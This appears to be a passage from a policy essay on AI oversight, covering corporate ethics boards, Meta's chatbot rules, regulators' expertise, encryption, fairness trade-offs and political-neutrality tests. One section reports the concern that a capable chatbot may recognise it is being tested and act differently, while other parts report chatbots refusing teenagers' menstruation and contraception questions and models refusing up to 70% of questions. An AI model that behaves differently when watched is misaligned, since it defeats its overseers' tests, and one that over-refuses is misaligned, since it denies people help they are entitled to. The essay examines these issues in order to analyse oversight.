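| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Machine learning, military cybersecurity, law, business | A delay or halt to a release |
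| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Global health, national security, public policy and, at first, AI safety research | The election of directors, up to a majority of the board |

Google announced its AI council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, before it had met. The eight members were to meet four times a year and write feedback on the company's AI projects, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. Three of them, Joanna Bryson, De Kai and Bubacarr Bah, did research in AI or mathematics, so the council had enough technical knowledge. The dispute was about other members. In an open letter reported by Fortune (2019), Google employees demanded the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Other critics objected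 to Dyan Gibbens, whose company develops autonomous systems for the defence industry. Google later conceded that the council "can't function as we wanted" in a note added to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). A company that gives moral questions to a board still has to choose its members, and people who disagree about those questions will also disagree about who should serve.

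Axon's board lasted longer and achieved more. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members said they had seen the board influence Axon to keep facial recognition out of its products and withdraw a tool for collecting social media data. In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, for use only where a police officer might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8 to 4 against the trial, but knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also worked out what controls a responsible trial would need.

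On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and connect them to live surveillance cameras. Members of its ethics board had pleaded with the company not to, and nine of them resigned on 6 June. Axon paused the project the same day, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The resignations achieved what the board's vote had not, but members who resign cannot use that tactic again. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

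DeepMind Health's reviewers handled technical questions differently, by paying for expertise they lacked. The company, which belonged to Google's AI laboratory, worked with British hospitals on an app that warned doctors about kidney injuries. From 2016 it let a panel of unpaid outsiders, led by the biochemist and former member of Parliament Julian Huppert, examine this work and publish a report each year. The panel hired a specialist firm to look for weaknesses in the company's computer security, and the firm found only minor ones. In 2018 the reviewers warned that DeepMind's ties to Google's parent company might give it too much market power over health services. That November DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google. The reviewers had no say in that decision, and their panel closed.

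### OpenAI's council and adult mode

OpenAI introduced its council on 14 October 2025. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company said that members would advise on how AI should behave in sensitive situations, but that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". Some members had already helped decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the message that tells parents their child may be in distress.

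Hours after OpenAI introduced its wellbeing advisors, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". That is a fair objection to a company imposing its own morals on adults, but OpenAI had no elected mandate to lift the restriction either.

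The council met OpenAI's representatives in January 2026 and unanimously opposed the plan, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would gain access. OpenAI told them it was going ahead.

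In March OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) attributed the pushback to staff and investors and did not mention the council. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) included the advisers but suggested that the investors may have been decisive, because they saw little profit in return for the damage to OpenAI's reputation. It also reported that models trained on sexual material produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which OpenAI found hard to filter out. The council's warning may have added to the pressure, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

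### A committee and a trust with more power

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, unlike its well-being council, can delay a model's release until the company deals with its concerns. The committee is part of the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who has published research on defeating chatbots' safeguards, has chaired it since September 2024. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that the committee would keep its power to halt releases. An overseer without its own engineers can therefore protect the authority of somebody inside the company who understands the technology, but it may not find out how well this works. Kolter told the Associated Press soon after the restructuring that he couldn't say whether the committee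 had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, is further removed from the models. Its trustees own no stake in the company and can elect a growing share of its directors, up to a majority. One of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano, had helped develop RLHF, but he left in 2024 for a job at the US government's AI safety institute. Trustees can replace directors who neglect safety, a power none of the four advisory bodies had. But electing directors is a slow way to change a model's behavior, such as how it talks to teenagers, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

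### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training chatbots. The Reuters story, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, said the rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and write a false story about a living person as long as it added a disclaimer.

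According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved these rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta said the examples about children were errors and contradicted its policies. It removed them within weeks of receiving Reuters' questions, but left other passages that Reuters had flagged unchanged and declined to share the new version.

Seeing what was wrong with the rule about children took no engineering knowledge, and some of Meta's staff had raised related concerns much earlier. In January 2024 the head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors, according to internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), a Reuters report on the messages, quotes an employee who said the staff had "pushed hard for parental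 controls" but that the AI leadership refused and cited a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meta called the documents cherry-picked and pointed out that they also show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and stop adults from creating underage romantic ones.

By September 2025 Meta had written new rules for its chatbots' conversations with teenagers. The rules banned sensual content, but also advice on puberty, contraception, menstruation and consent, according to Mother Jones' *Leaked docs reveal Meta's crackdown on access to abortion info* (2026). Meta replied that its chatbots still gave teenagers facts about sexual health and withheld only advice and opinions. But when a Mother Jones reporter used an account set up to look like a teenager's, the chatbot declined to discuss menstruation or contraception at all. Sometimes it began an answer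 and then erased it, which suggests that a separate filter was removing the model's answers. A paediatrician on an ethics board would probably have pointed out that a girl asking about her first period is in a very different position from one whom a chatbot is courting.

Meta could rewrite its chatbot rules in weeks, but changing the chatbots' behavior took longer. Tests by Common Sense Media in late 2025 and early 2026 found that Meta AI still sometimes sent sexual content to teenagers, according to Hindustan Times. In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to its companion chatbots until it could build a new version. The Oversight Board could not have overturned these rules, because its binding powers covered posts, not instructions for chatbots.

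### Research ethics committees

Universities and hospitals have committees that must approve most studies on people before they begin. These committees can block a study, a power that company ethics boards usually lack. They also include lay members. In the US, federal rules require at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific. These committees can show how a powerful ethics board copes when it knows little about AI.

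Studies of the committees suggest that many are poorly prepared. Agata Ferretti and colleagues interviewed members of all seven Swiss regional committees for *The Challenges of Big Data for Research Ethics Committees*, published in 2022. The members had little experience of reviewing studies that use very large datasets, had too little expertise in data science, and weren't sure how to reduce the risks. The same year, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found that many committees lacked the resources, expertise and training to deal with AI research. Both studies relied mainly on interviews and discussions, so they don't show what proportion of bad AI studies the committees approve.

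Some of the trouble comes from what the committees are allowed to consider. Governments created them in response to medical scandals, so they concentrate on the people who take part in a study. Under American rules, they should not consider the long-term effects of applying a study's results. If the volunteers were safe, a committee could approve an experiment that teaches a chatbot to be more persuasive, but it would have no authority to ask who might use the chatbot later.

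Stanford University tried to fill this gap with a separate panel, with members from computer science, philosophy, medicine, sociology and other departments. Researchers who applied for certain AI grants had to describe the risks their work posed to society and how they would reduce them, and received no money until the panel was satisfied. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel had reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said it had influenced the design of their project. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a mixed panel with control over funding can change technical work before it starts.

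### What a lay member can settle

A lay member of an ethics board can decide whether a chatbot may flirt with a child by reading the rule and voting. She can also decide whether it should answer a 14-year-old's question about contraception, though it would help to hear from a doctor first. Reasonable people will disagree about some questions of this kind, such as what it means for a chatbot to be politically neutral, and an engineering degree won't help them agree.

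An ethics board can't settle by discussion whether a model trained on erotic writing will avoid scenes of incest. Someone has to train such a model, or examine an existing one, and count how often it writes them. Finding out whether a filter that blocks sexual conversation also blocks questions about menstruation requires a test too. A board can ask for these tests and understand the results, but it needs an engineer to run them.

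Many decisions have both a technical part and an ethical part. OpenAI planned to keep children out of ChatGPT's adult mode with software that estimates a user's age. At one point the software classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to Hindustan Times. At that rate, about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 could have got in. The Next Web gave an error rate of about 10%, apparently for users of all ages. A board member should ask which kind of error a figure measures, because wrongly shutting out an adult does less harm than wrongly admitting a child.

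Such software usually gives each user a score, and the company chooses the score above which it treats a user as an adult. The first column of figures below uses the reported 12%, and the other percentages are invented.

| Setting | Minors admitted | Minors admitted per week | Adults asked for identity documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 12% | 12 million | 5% |
| Stricter | 3% | 3 million | 25% |

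Measuring the percentages takes an engineer, but choosing between the rows is a moral decision, because the stricter setting keeps out another 9 million children a week by asking another fifth of all adults for their documents. A lay board is as well qualified to make that decision as anybody at OpenAI.

The board may still choose badly if the company has left an option out of the table. A better age predictor could reduce both errors. OpenAI could also demand documents from everyone who wants adult mode, or not offer it. If the company says a better predictor is infeasible and the members believe it, they will vote on the two remaining rows without knowing that a third was possible. In this way, a company can use a technical claim to settle a moral question before the board discusses it. To guard against this, a board needs at least one member who can ask what the company tried, or the money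 to hire somebody who can. If the hired expert and the company's engineers then disagree, lay members have to decide whom to believe.

Boards can also ask useful questions after they have approved a system. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI* (2026), points out that a company may keep relying on an approval after the system has changed. A tool that a board approved for summarising documents may end up ranking job applicants, or a supplier's update may change how it behaves. She recommends that boards ask what the system now does and who relies on it, and treat important updates as a reason to reopen the approval. Members don't need a technical background to ask this, but somebody has to tell them when the system is updated.

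### Lack of knowledge or lack of power

In the cases that reached the public, lack of power was a bigger problem for the advisers and objectors than lack of knowledge. Members of Axon's ethics board understood the drones well enough to reject a milder version of the plan. OpenAI's advisers saw that children would get into adult mode, and the company's own error rate supported them. The people who objected at Meta worked in child safety. Adding engineers to any of these groups would probably not have changed the company's decision.

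Knowledge is also easier for a board to acquire than power. DeepMind Health's reviewers hired a security firm, and any board with a modest budget could do something similar, but it couldn't buy a veto. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose giving a board binding powers, so the power will often have to come from outside the company, as it did when Parliament created the embryo authority and when two attorneys general protected OpenAI's committee.

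But the public cases are a biased sample. Members who see a problem and lose the argument may resign or talk to a reporter, which makes the dispute public, while members who wrongly accept that something can't be done have no reason to do either. Boards may therefore fail for lack of knowledge much more often than the known cases suggest. The Swiss committees are some evidence for this, since they could stop a study but their members doubted their own understanding of the risks.

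## The view that overseers should not set what they cannot judge

Some critics of regulation think that officials who understand AI no better than the Swiss committees did should refrain from regulating it. They accept that AI can do harm, but argue that officials who can't judge what is feasible will give developers orders that are impossible to follow, do more harm than good or soon go out of date.

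On this view, hiring engineers would not be enough, because nobody has all the knowledge an official would need. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) takes the argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that useful knowledge exists only in fragments, spread among the people who act on it. To regulate self-driving cars well, lawmakers would need to know what the sensors can do, which they could perhaps learn. They would also need to know how drivers behave in each community, how much risk people there accept and the condition of the roads. Nobody has written most of this down, and some of it doesn't exist until a person has to make a choice.

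The same could be true of chatbots. One company's engineers may have learned that training against flattery made their model curt with grieving people, while the developer of a small companion app may know which warnings drive its users to a rival. An official could collect such facts, but they would soon be out of date. Dickinson quotes Maureen Ohlhausen, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, who warned in 2014 that what a regulator learns about a changing industry can quickly become stale. The official would also depend on the companies for the facts, which raises the risk of regulatory capture.

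Dickinson's main example of a statute that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking. Congress wrote it in 1986 with intruders into government systems in mind, and in 1996 extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act also punishes people who exceed their "authorized access". By the 2000s, prosecutors could argue that this included an employee who checked her personal email at work. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, when it ruled six to three. The example supports Dickinson's argument less than it seems to, because he recommends general laws over detailed ones, and most of the trouble came from a phrase that was too general.

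Dickinson would leave most harms from AI to the courts, which would apply old rules on negligence, fraud and defective products after somebody has been hurt. Judges can sometimes do this without knowing what went wrong inside the machine. In 2013 a federal court allowed a case over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars to go ahead, although the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software fault. An attorney general who sues under consumer protection law already does roughly what Dickinson recommends. The sixteen demands in the December letter are closer to what he opposes.

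But courts soon face the technical question too. Several states want orders that would change how ChatGPT treats young users, and a judge who writes such an order has to know what OpenAI can do. Waiting for harm also means that people get hurt first, as families did in the countries that allowed thalidomide. Hayek's point is a stronger objection to officials who prescribe a method than to those who limit the harm and let companies find the method, as Congress did when it told carmakers to cut emissions by 90%.

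### Demands that contradict each other

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether developers could comply with the most popular American proposals. It defines a proposal as technically feasible if engineers agree on how to carry it out. A proposal can fail this test because the technology doesn't exist, because its terms have several conflicting technical meanings, or because the available methods sacrifice one value for another. A rule that every AI system must explain its predictions fails in all three ways, because existing methods work poorly on the most advanced systems, specialists disagree about which methods to use, and some methods make the system less accurate.

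Fairness shows how a reasonable official could demand something mathematically impossible. Suppose software flags defendants who are likely to reoffend, and an official wants it to treat two groups equally in three ways. When it flags someone, it should be right equally often in both groups. It should catch the same share of reoffenders in both. And it should wrongly flag the same share of the people who would not reoffend. In this invented example, the software meets the first two demands:

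| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 (80% of flags) | 160 (80% of flags) |
| Share of reoffenders caught | 80% | 80% |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

No amount of engineering can meet the third demand along with the first two. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and some flags are wrong, a system that meets the first two demands will wrongly flag people in the groups at different rates. A developer that told the official it could not meet all three would be right. The official would then have to decide which kind of equality matters most, which is not a technical question.

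Other judgements of infeasibility go out of date as fast as the rules do. Guha and colleagues gave text watermarking as an example of a technology that might not exist. Such a watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in a chatbot's choice of words that software can later detect. Two months before their article appeared, Google DeepMind published a text watermark that it had tested on about 20 million replies from its Gemini chatbot. Rewording the text can still weaken the pattern, so feasibility is still disputed, but a regulator that had rejected watermarking as infeasible would have had to reconsider almost immediately.

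### Encryption

The best-known case of officials mistaking a real obstacle for unwillingness is the argument over encrypted messages. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. Companies that carry these messages, such as WhatsApp and Signal, therefore have no key to give the police. Since the 1990s, officials in several countries have asked companies to build in access that only the authorities could use.

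In July 2015 fifteen computer security specialists, led by Harold Abelson, argued in *Keys Under Doormats* that nobody could safely give the police access to encrypted messages. Good messaging apps keep creating new keys and deleting old ones, so a thief who steals today's key can't read yesterday's messages. To let the police read old messages, a company would have to store the keys or lock every message with an extra, long-lasting key. Criminals and foreign spies would then try to steal those keys, and one theft could expose millions of people. Every app would also need complicated new code, which attackers could search for mistakes. If one government could demand access, others would demand it too.

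They had evidence that this could happen. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in Greece took over the wiretapping functions of Vodafone's network and listened to calls on about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

James Comey, then director of the FBI, told senators the same week that he wasn't sure the companies had really tried. When Malcolm Turnbull, Australia's prime minister, faced a similar objection two years later, he said that the laws of mathematics were commendable but that only Australian law applied in Australia.

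The specialists had no mathematical proof that the demand was impossible. Any company can easily build access by keeping a copy of its users' keys, but nobody knows how to build access that only the authorities can use. An official without technical training could have learned this by asking which part of the demand was impossible. She could also have noticed that many of the fifteen specialists were academics with no messaging service to protect.

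Officials with more expertise made a more precise demand. In 2018 two technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, suggested that a company could silently add an investigator to a conversation without changing the encryption. Critics answered that the app would have to deceive its users about who was listening, and that attackers could exploit the same method. Neither side persuaded the other, but they were now arguing about a design and its risks rather than whether the companies had tried.

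Later events supported the specialists. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information related to court-ordered wiretaps. The US government's cybersecurity agency then advised likely targets of such hackers to use end-to-end encryption.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages, or to use its best endeavours to develop such technology. WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather leave the country than weaken their encryption. On 6 September 2023 a minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could order this only where it was "technically feasible" and could not require technology that didn't exist. The government kept the power in the Act, and both sides claimed victory.

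The minister's promise depends on what "feasible" means. An app could scan pictures on the user's phone before encrypting them. Apple announced such a system in August 2021, and within weeks outside researchers produced pairs of different images that its matching software treated as identical. Apple gave up the plan in December 2022. A minister could call phone scanning feasible because Apple had designed a system for it, while a cryptographer could disagree because nobody has made it safe. The Act requires Ofcom to obtain a report from a skilled person before it issues an order, so an expert must at least consider the question.

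Ofcom had not used the power by the end of 2025 and was still working on the accuracy standards that have to come first. Early in 2025 the British government had used a different law to secretly order Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup protection from British users, which left them less secure, as the critics would have predicted. The American director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a new order limited to British users' data. EU governments agreed in November 2025 on a draft law that would leave scanning voluntary. No government has shown a working system that gives access to the authorities alone.

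### Products that cannot work

Officials who lack technical knowledge also make the opposite mistake of believing sellers who promise the impossible. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems said to perform a task that no AI could ever perform. Common examples include software said to read criminality, sexuality or emotions from a face. The Israeli company Faception has claimed it can tell from a photograph whether someone is a terrorist. In 2018 the EU began testing a system at its borders that supposedly detected lies from travellers' tiny facial movements.

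Emotion recognition depends on the theory that everyone expresses each feeling in the same way, which psychologists have repeatedly found to be false. The first draft of the EU's AI Act nevertheless required only that companies tell people when they were using it. Campaigners objected that this requirement would make a product with no scientific basis seem respectable. The final Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but exempts law enforcement. In the US, the federal standards agency defended some emotion recognition as "emerging experimental" work.

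Sharma acknowledges that people disagree about which systems belong on the list. For example, software may be able to predict how most people would label a face without detecting what the person feels. A buyer can learn a lot by asking the seller exactly what the software predicts.

Holding back doesn't protect an official from this mistake. A border agency offered a lie detector has to buy it or turn it down, and either decision involves judging whether it works. Such claims are often easy to test. In the 2000s Iraq spent tens of millions of dollars on the ADE 651, a handheld "bomb detector" with no working electronics. Anyone could have exposed it by hiding explosives in one of ten sealed boxes, asking the seller to find them, and repeating the test a few dozen times. The British businessman who sold it went to prison in 2013.

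### Crash tests and chatbots

A deeper objection is that even well-designed tests of AI can't give officials what they want. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety test is useful only with a causal theory that connects its results to situations nobody has tested. A regulator crashes a car at 56 km/h and concludes that the car would also protect its passengers at 40 km/h. Newton's second law justifies this conclusion, because a slower crash involves less deceleration and therefore less force.

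No such law covers deep learning, the method behind chatbots. Nobody chooses the features a deep learning model relies on. It picks up whatever patterns in its training data help it give the right output, including accidental ones. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. By chance, every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that refused every request containing "help" would get a perfect score but still answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". A longer list might contain another accidental pattern that nobody has noticed.

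They also doubt that mathematics can replace the missing theory. Nobody knows an efficient general method for proving even that a language model will start every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input.

However, they overstate the contrast with cars. A regulator can use Newton's laws to relate fast crashes to slow ones, but not to predict which part of the car will be hit. In 2012 an American insurers' institute began crashing cars so that only the front corner struck the barrier. Only three of the first eleven models did acceptably well, although the cars had passed the older tests. Companies in any industry can tailor a product to a test, and some carmakers then strengthened the driver's side, which the institute tested, more than the passenger's.

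Testers can also learn something without a causal theory if they take a random sample. Suppose they draw 10,000 conversations at random from real use and find no harmful replies. If the true rate of harmful replies were 3 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

so they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that. This tells them nothing about a new version of the model, or about users who set out to break it. It also leaves room for a lot of harm, because a service with a billion conversations a week could still produce almost 300,000 harmful replies. The argument therefore succeeds against an official who wants a guarantee, but not against one who wants to know whether a change in the system prompt halved the flattery.

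A developer can sometimes guarantee how a product behaves even when it can't guarantee how the model inside behaves. For example, a few lines of ordinary code, run on the model's output, could capitalise the first letter of every sentence. No one can write a few lines of code that recognise cruelty, but a company can keep a toy from connecting to the internet or limit it to a fixed set of stories. Stanovsky and colleagues still want governments to regulate AI, with a human approving every decision in high-risk uses and prominent warning labels on everything else.

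### When the overseer's expertise runs out

Unlike the talking toy, a more capable AI system might detect that it is being tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, accepts that overseers can currently manage with interactional expertise, meaning enough knowledge of a field to question its specialists, but argues that this begins to fall short as AI systems become more capable.

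COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is a trade secret, but it is simple enough for any statistician to check once a court orders its owner to hand it over. An advanced chatbot may recognise a test and behave differently during it, so an official with all its weights and training records might still not know how it would act in ordinary use. Rost contrasts this with nuclear inspections, where an inspector can count centrifuges without being as clever as the physicists who run them. Nobody can count a model's abilities this way, and a test that fails to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

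People who can't follow an argument usually decide whom to trust by looking at how rival experts answer one another, whether most experts agree, who has been right before and who has something to gain. All of this depends on a community of humans who understand the subject. If a system became too capable for any specialist to understand, laypeople would have nobody to consult. Rost's earlier companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), makes the underlying argument that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds.

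Rost rated several existing arrangements on six requirements, including legitimacy, accountability and the power to correct mistakes, to see whether the strain is already visible. The arrangements appear here in order of how far the AI outstrips its overseers.

| Arrangement | Requirements rated "strained" or "failing", out of six |
|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | 3 |
| AI medical devices under the FDA | 1 |
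| EU AI Act | 3 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | 4 |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The evidence is weak. Rost made all the ratings alone, and without the last row there is hardly a trend. The overseers of the most capable systems are also the newest and have the fewest legal powers, which could explain their poor ratings just as well. Rost acknowledges both problems and offers the pattern only as a hypothesis.

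The paper also gives little reason to leave developers alone. Developers' voluntary commitments did worst, since the companies write the standards, test themselves against them and interpret the results. Rost also points out that a regulator can order a company to shut a system down without understanding how it works. An overseer can answer many questions about a chatbot's values without being its intellectual equal. For example, a mother who reads that a chatbot told her daughter to keep secrets from her needs no expertise to see what is wrong.

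### What follows if overseers hold back

If nobody can predict what a deep learning model will do, the developer can't either. A company can't argue that its model is too opaque for officials to set limits and also assure them that it is safe. Such opacity would be a reason for fewer releases or more human supervision, and it gives developers no special claim to set the limits themselves.

The argument about causal theories is also hard to reconcile with the argument from scattered knowledge. Hayek argued that people in an industry know things that officials don't, whereas the argument about causal theories is that nobody knows them. Both can be true of different questions. For example, OpenAI knows which training methods it has tried against flattery, but nobody knows what its next model will say in every conversation. A developer that invokes both arguments should have to explain which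 kind of ignorance it means, because an overseer can ask for knowledge that exists inside the company.

If officials don't set a chatbot's values, someone else does. When Apple gave up scanning for images of child abuse, it chose, perhaps rightly, between privacy and child protection for more than a billion people, who had no vote. Guha and colleagues, who are cautious about heavy regulation, warn governments not to assume that private bodies can turn values such as fairness into neutral technical rules, because the trade-offs remain whoever writes the rules.

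They recommend starting with rules that reduce officials' ignorance, such as requiring developers to report harmful incidents. The Attorneys General asked for something similar when they demanded a public log of sycophantic and delusional outputs. A developer can keep such a log even if it doesn't know how to prevent the next incident, so officials can require one without knowing what the developer can fix.

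## Which values and behaviours can be specified today

Critics who want officials to hold back and supporters who want the state to hire engineers disagree partly about how closely developers can make a model follow a stated rule. This is a factual question, and the answer depends on the rule. A few demands are mathematically impossible to meet. Developers can meet many others most of the time, and for at least one narrow prohibition they have measured how much compliance increases refusals and computing use.

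### Equal treatment of groups

The sentencing software in the earlier example met two demands for equal treatment but still wrongly flagged a larger share of harmless people in one group than in the other. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave an identity that explains why:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who would reoffend.
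- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the software misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who would not reoffend but whom the software flags anyway.

The identity comes from counting correct and wrong flags. In a group of N people, the software correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) people. For every correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 0.8 means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who would not reoffend gives the FPR.

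With the earlier example's PPV of 0.8 and FNR of 0.2, the two groups come out as follows:

- base rate of 50%: FPR = 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20
- base rate of 20%: FPR = 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

If both groups have the same PPV and FNR, only *p* can differ on the right-hand side, so different base rates give different false positive rates unless every flag is correct.

In 2016 ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program used in American courts to rate defendants' risk of reoffending. It found that the program had wrongly rated as higher risk about 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with about 23% of the white defendants who did not. The program's owner replied that its ratings were about equally accurate for both groups. Both statements could be true. Because the two groups had different rates of recorded reoffending, better programming could not have satisfied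 both sides completely.

An overseer can still choose which rates must be equal across groups, though she should see the consequences first. Suppose she requires a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups. Only half of the people flagged in the group with the lower base rate would then reoffend, compared with 80% in the other group. She could instead set a maximum, for example that the software may wrongly flag no more than 10% of harmless people in any group.

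She can also demand more accurate software. If the PPV rises to 0.95 and the FNR falls to 0.05, the false positive rates become 5% and 1.25%, and the gap between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3.75. A developer can therefore cite the identity to explain why some gap remains, but not to defend a large gap that comes from poor predictions. The same arithmetic would apply to a chatbot filter that flags users at risk of suicide, if the risk differs between age groups.

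### Political neutrality

No theorem of this kind covers political neutrality, but Jillian Fisher, Ruth Appel and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* that a fully neutral model is impossible. Training data, design choices and conversations with users all introduce political leanings, and people disagree about which answers are neutral. For example, if a user asks whether abortion should be legal, an answer that presents two sides frames the debate as having only two, and its choice of a term such as "fetus" or "unborn child" can also favour one side.

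Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. For example, a model can decline to answer, set out several reasonable views, or disclose that its answer leans one way. Each approach has a drawback. A model that refuses to discuss abortion favours nobody, but it is useless to a student writing an essay on the subject.

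The US government requires a version of neutrality in the language models it buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into their answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. The only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, so a critic could fairly say that its definition of neutrality favours one side.

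The order required the government's guidance to "account for technical limitations in complying", and it lets vendors satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. It also discourages agencies from demanding model weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's behaviour. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor still hasn't complied after a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor pays to remove the system.

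Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued the guidance as director of the Office of Management and Budget. This memo, M-26-04, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires two years after its date of 11 December 2025 unless the director decides otherwise. It sets out two levels of disclosure:

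| Agencies must ask every vendor for | Agencies may also ask for |
|---|---|
| A policy on acceptable use | System prompts and the kinds of output that filters block |
| Summary documents on the model, system or data | Results and methods of tests for political bias |
| Guides for users | Training or development done outside the US |
| A way for users to report biased answers | Changes made to comply with foreign or state rules |

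A vendor could provide everything in the left-hand column without having tested its model for political bias. The memo sets no pass mark and doesn't specify which technical limitations count. It directs agencies to write the relevant requirements into contracts so that they can end a contract when a vendor "refuses to take corrective action" after a violation. A procurement officer can recognise refusal more easily than bias, but the memo doesn't specify what should happen to a vendor that tries to correct its model and fails.

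The truth-seeking principle can also make models less useful. When OpenAI tested older Claude models on questions designed to draw out false statements, the models avoided many errors by refusing to answer as much as 70% of the time. A buyer who counts only false answers would prefer such a model to one that answers more questions and makes a few mistakes.

Developers' own tests show that neutrality can be measured once someone defines it. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the tested model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed signs of political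 bias.

Anthropic published a different test the next month. It used 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, and a grader checked whether the model had treated both equally well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the main grader, but it reported that two rivals had done better, which makes the results somewhat more believable.

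If the test is sound, Meta would have found it hard to claim that nobody could score above 66%. But a high score means only that a model treats both sides alike. A model could score high by being equally evasive with everyone, or by defending a well-supported claim and a false one equally strongly, which would violate the truth-seeking principle. An agency that wants both principles needs a separate test for each and must decide which takes priority when they conflict.

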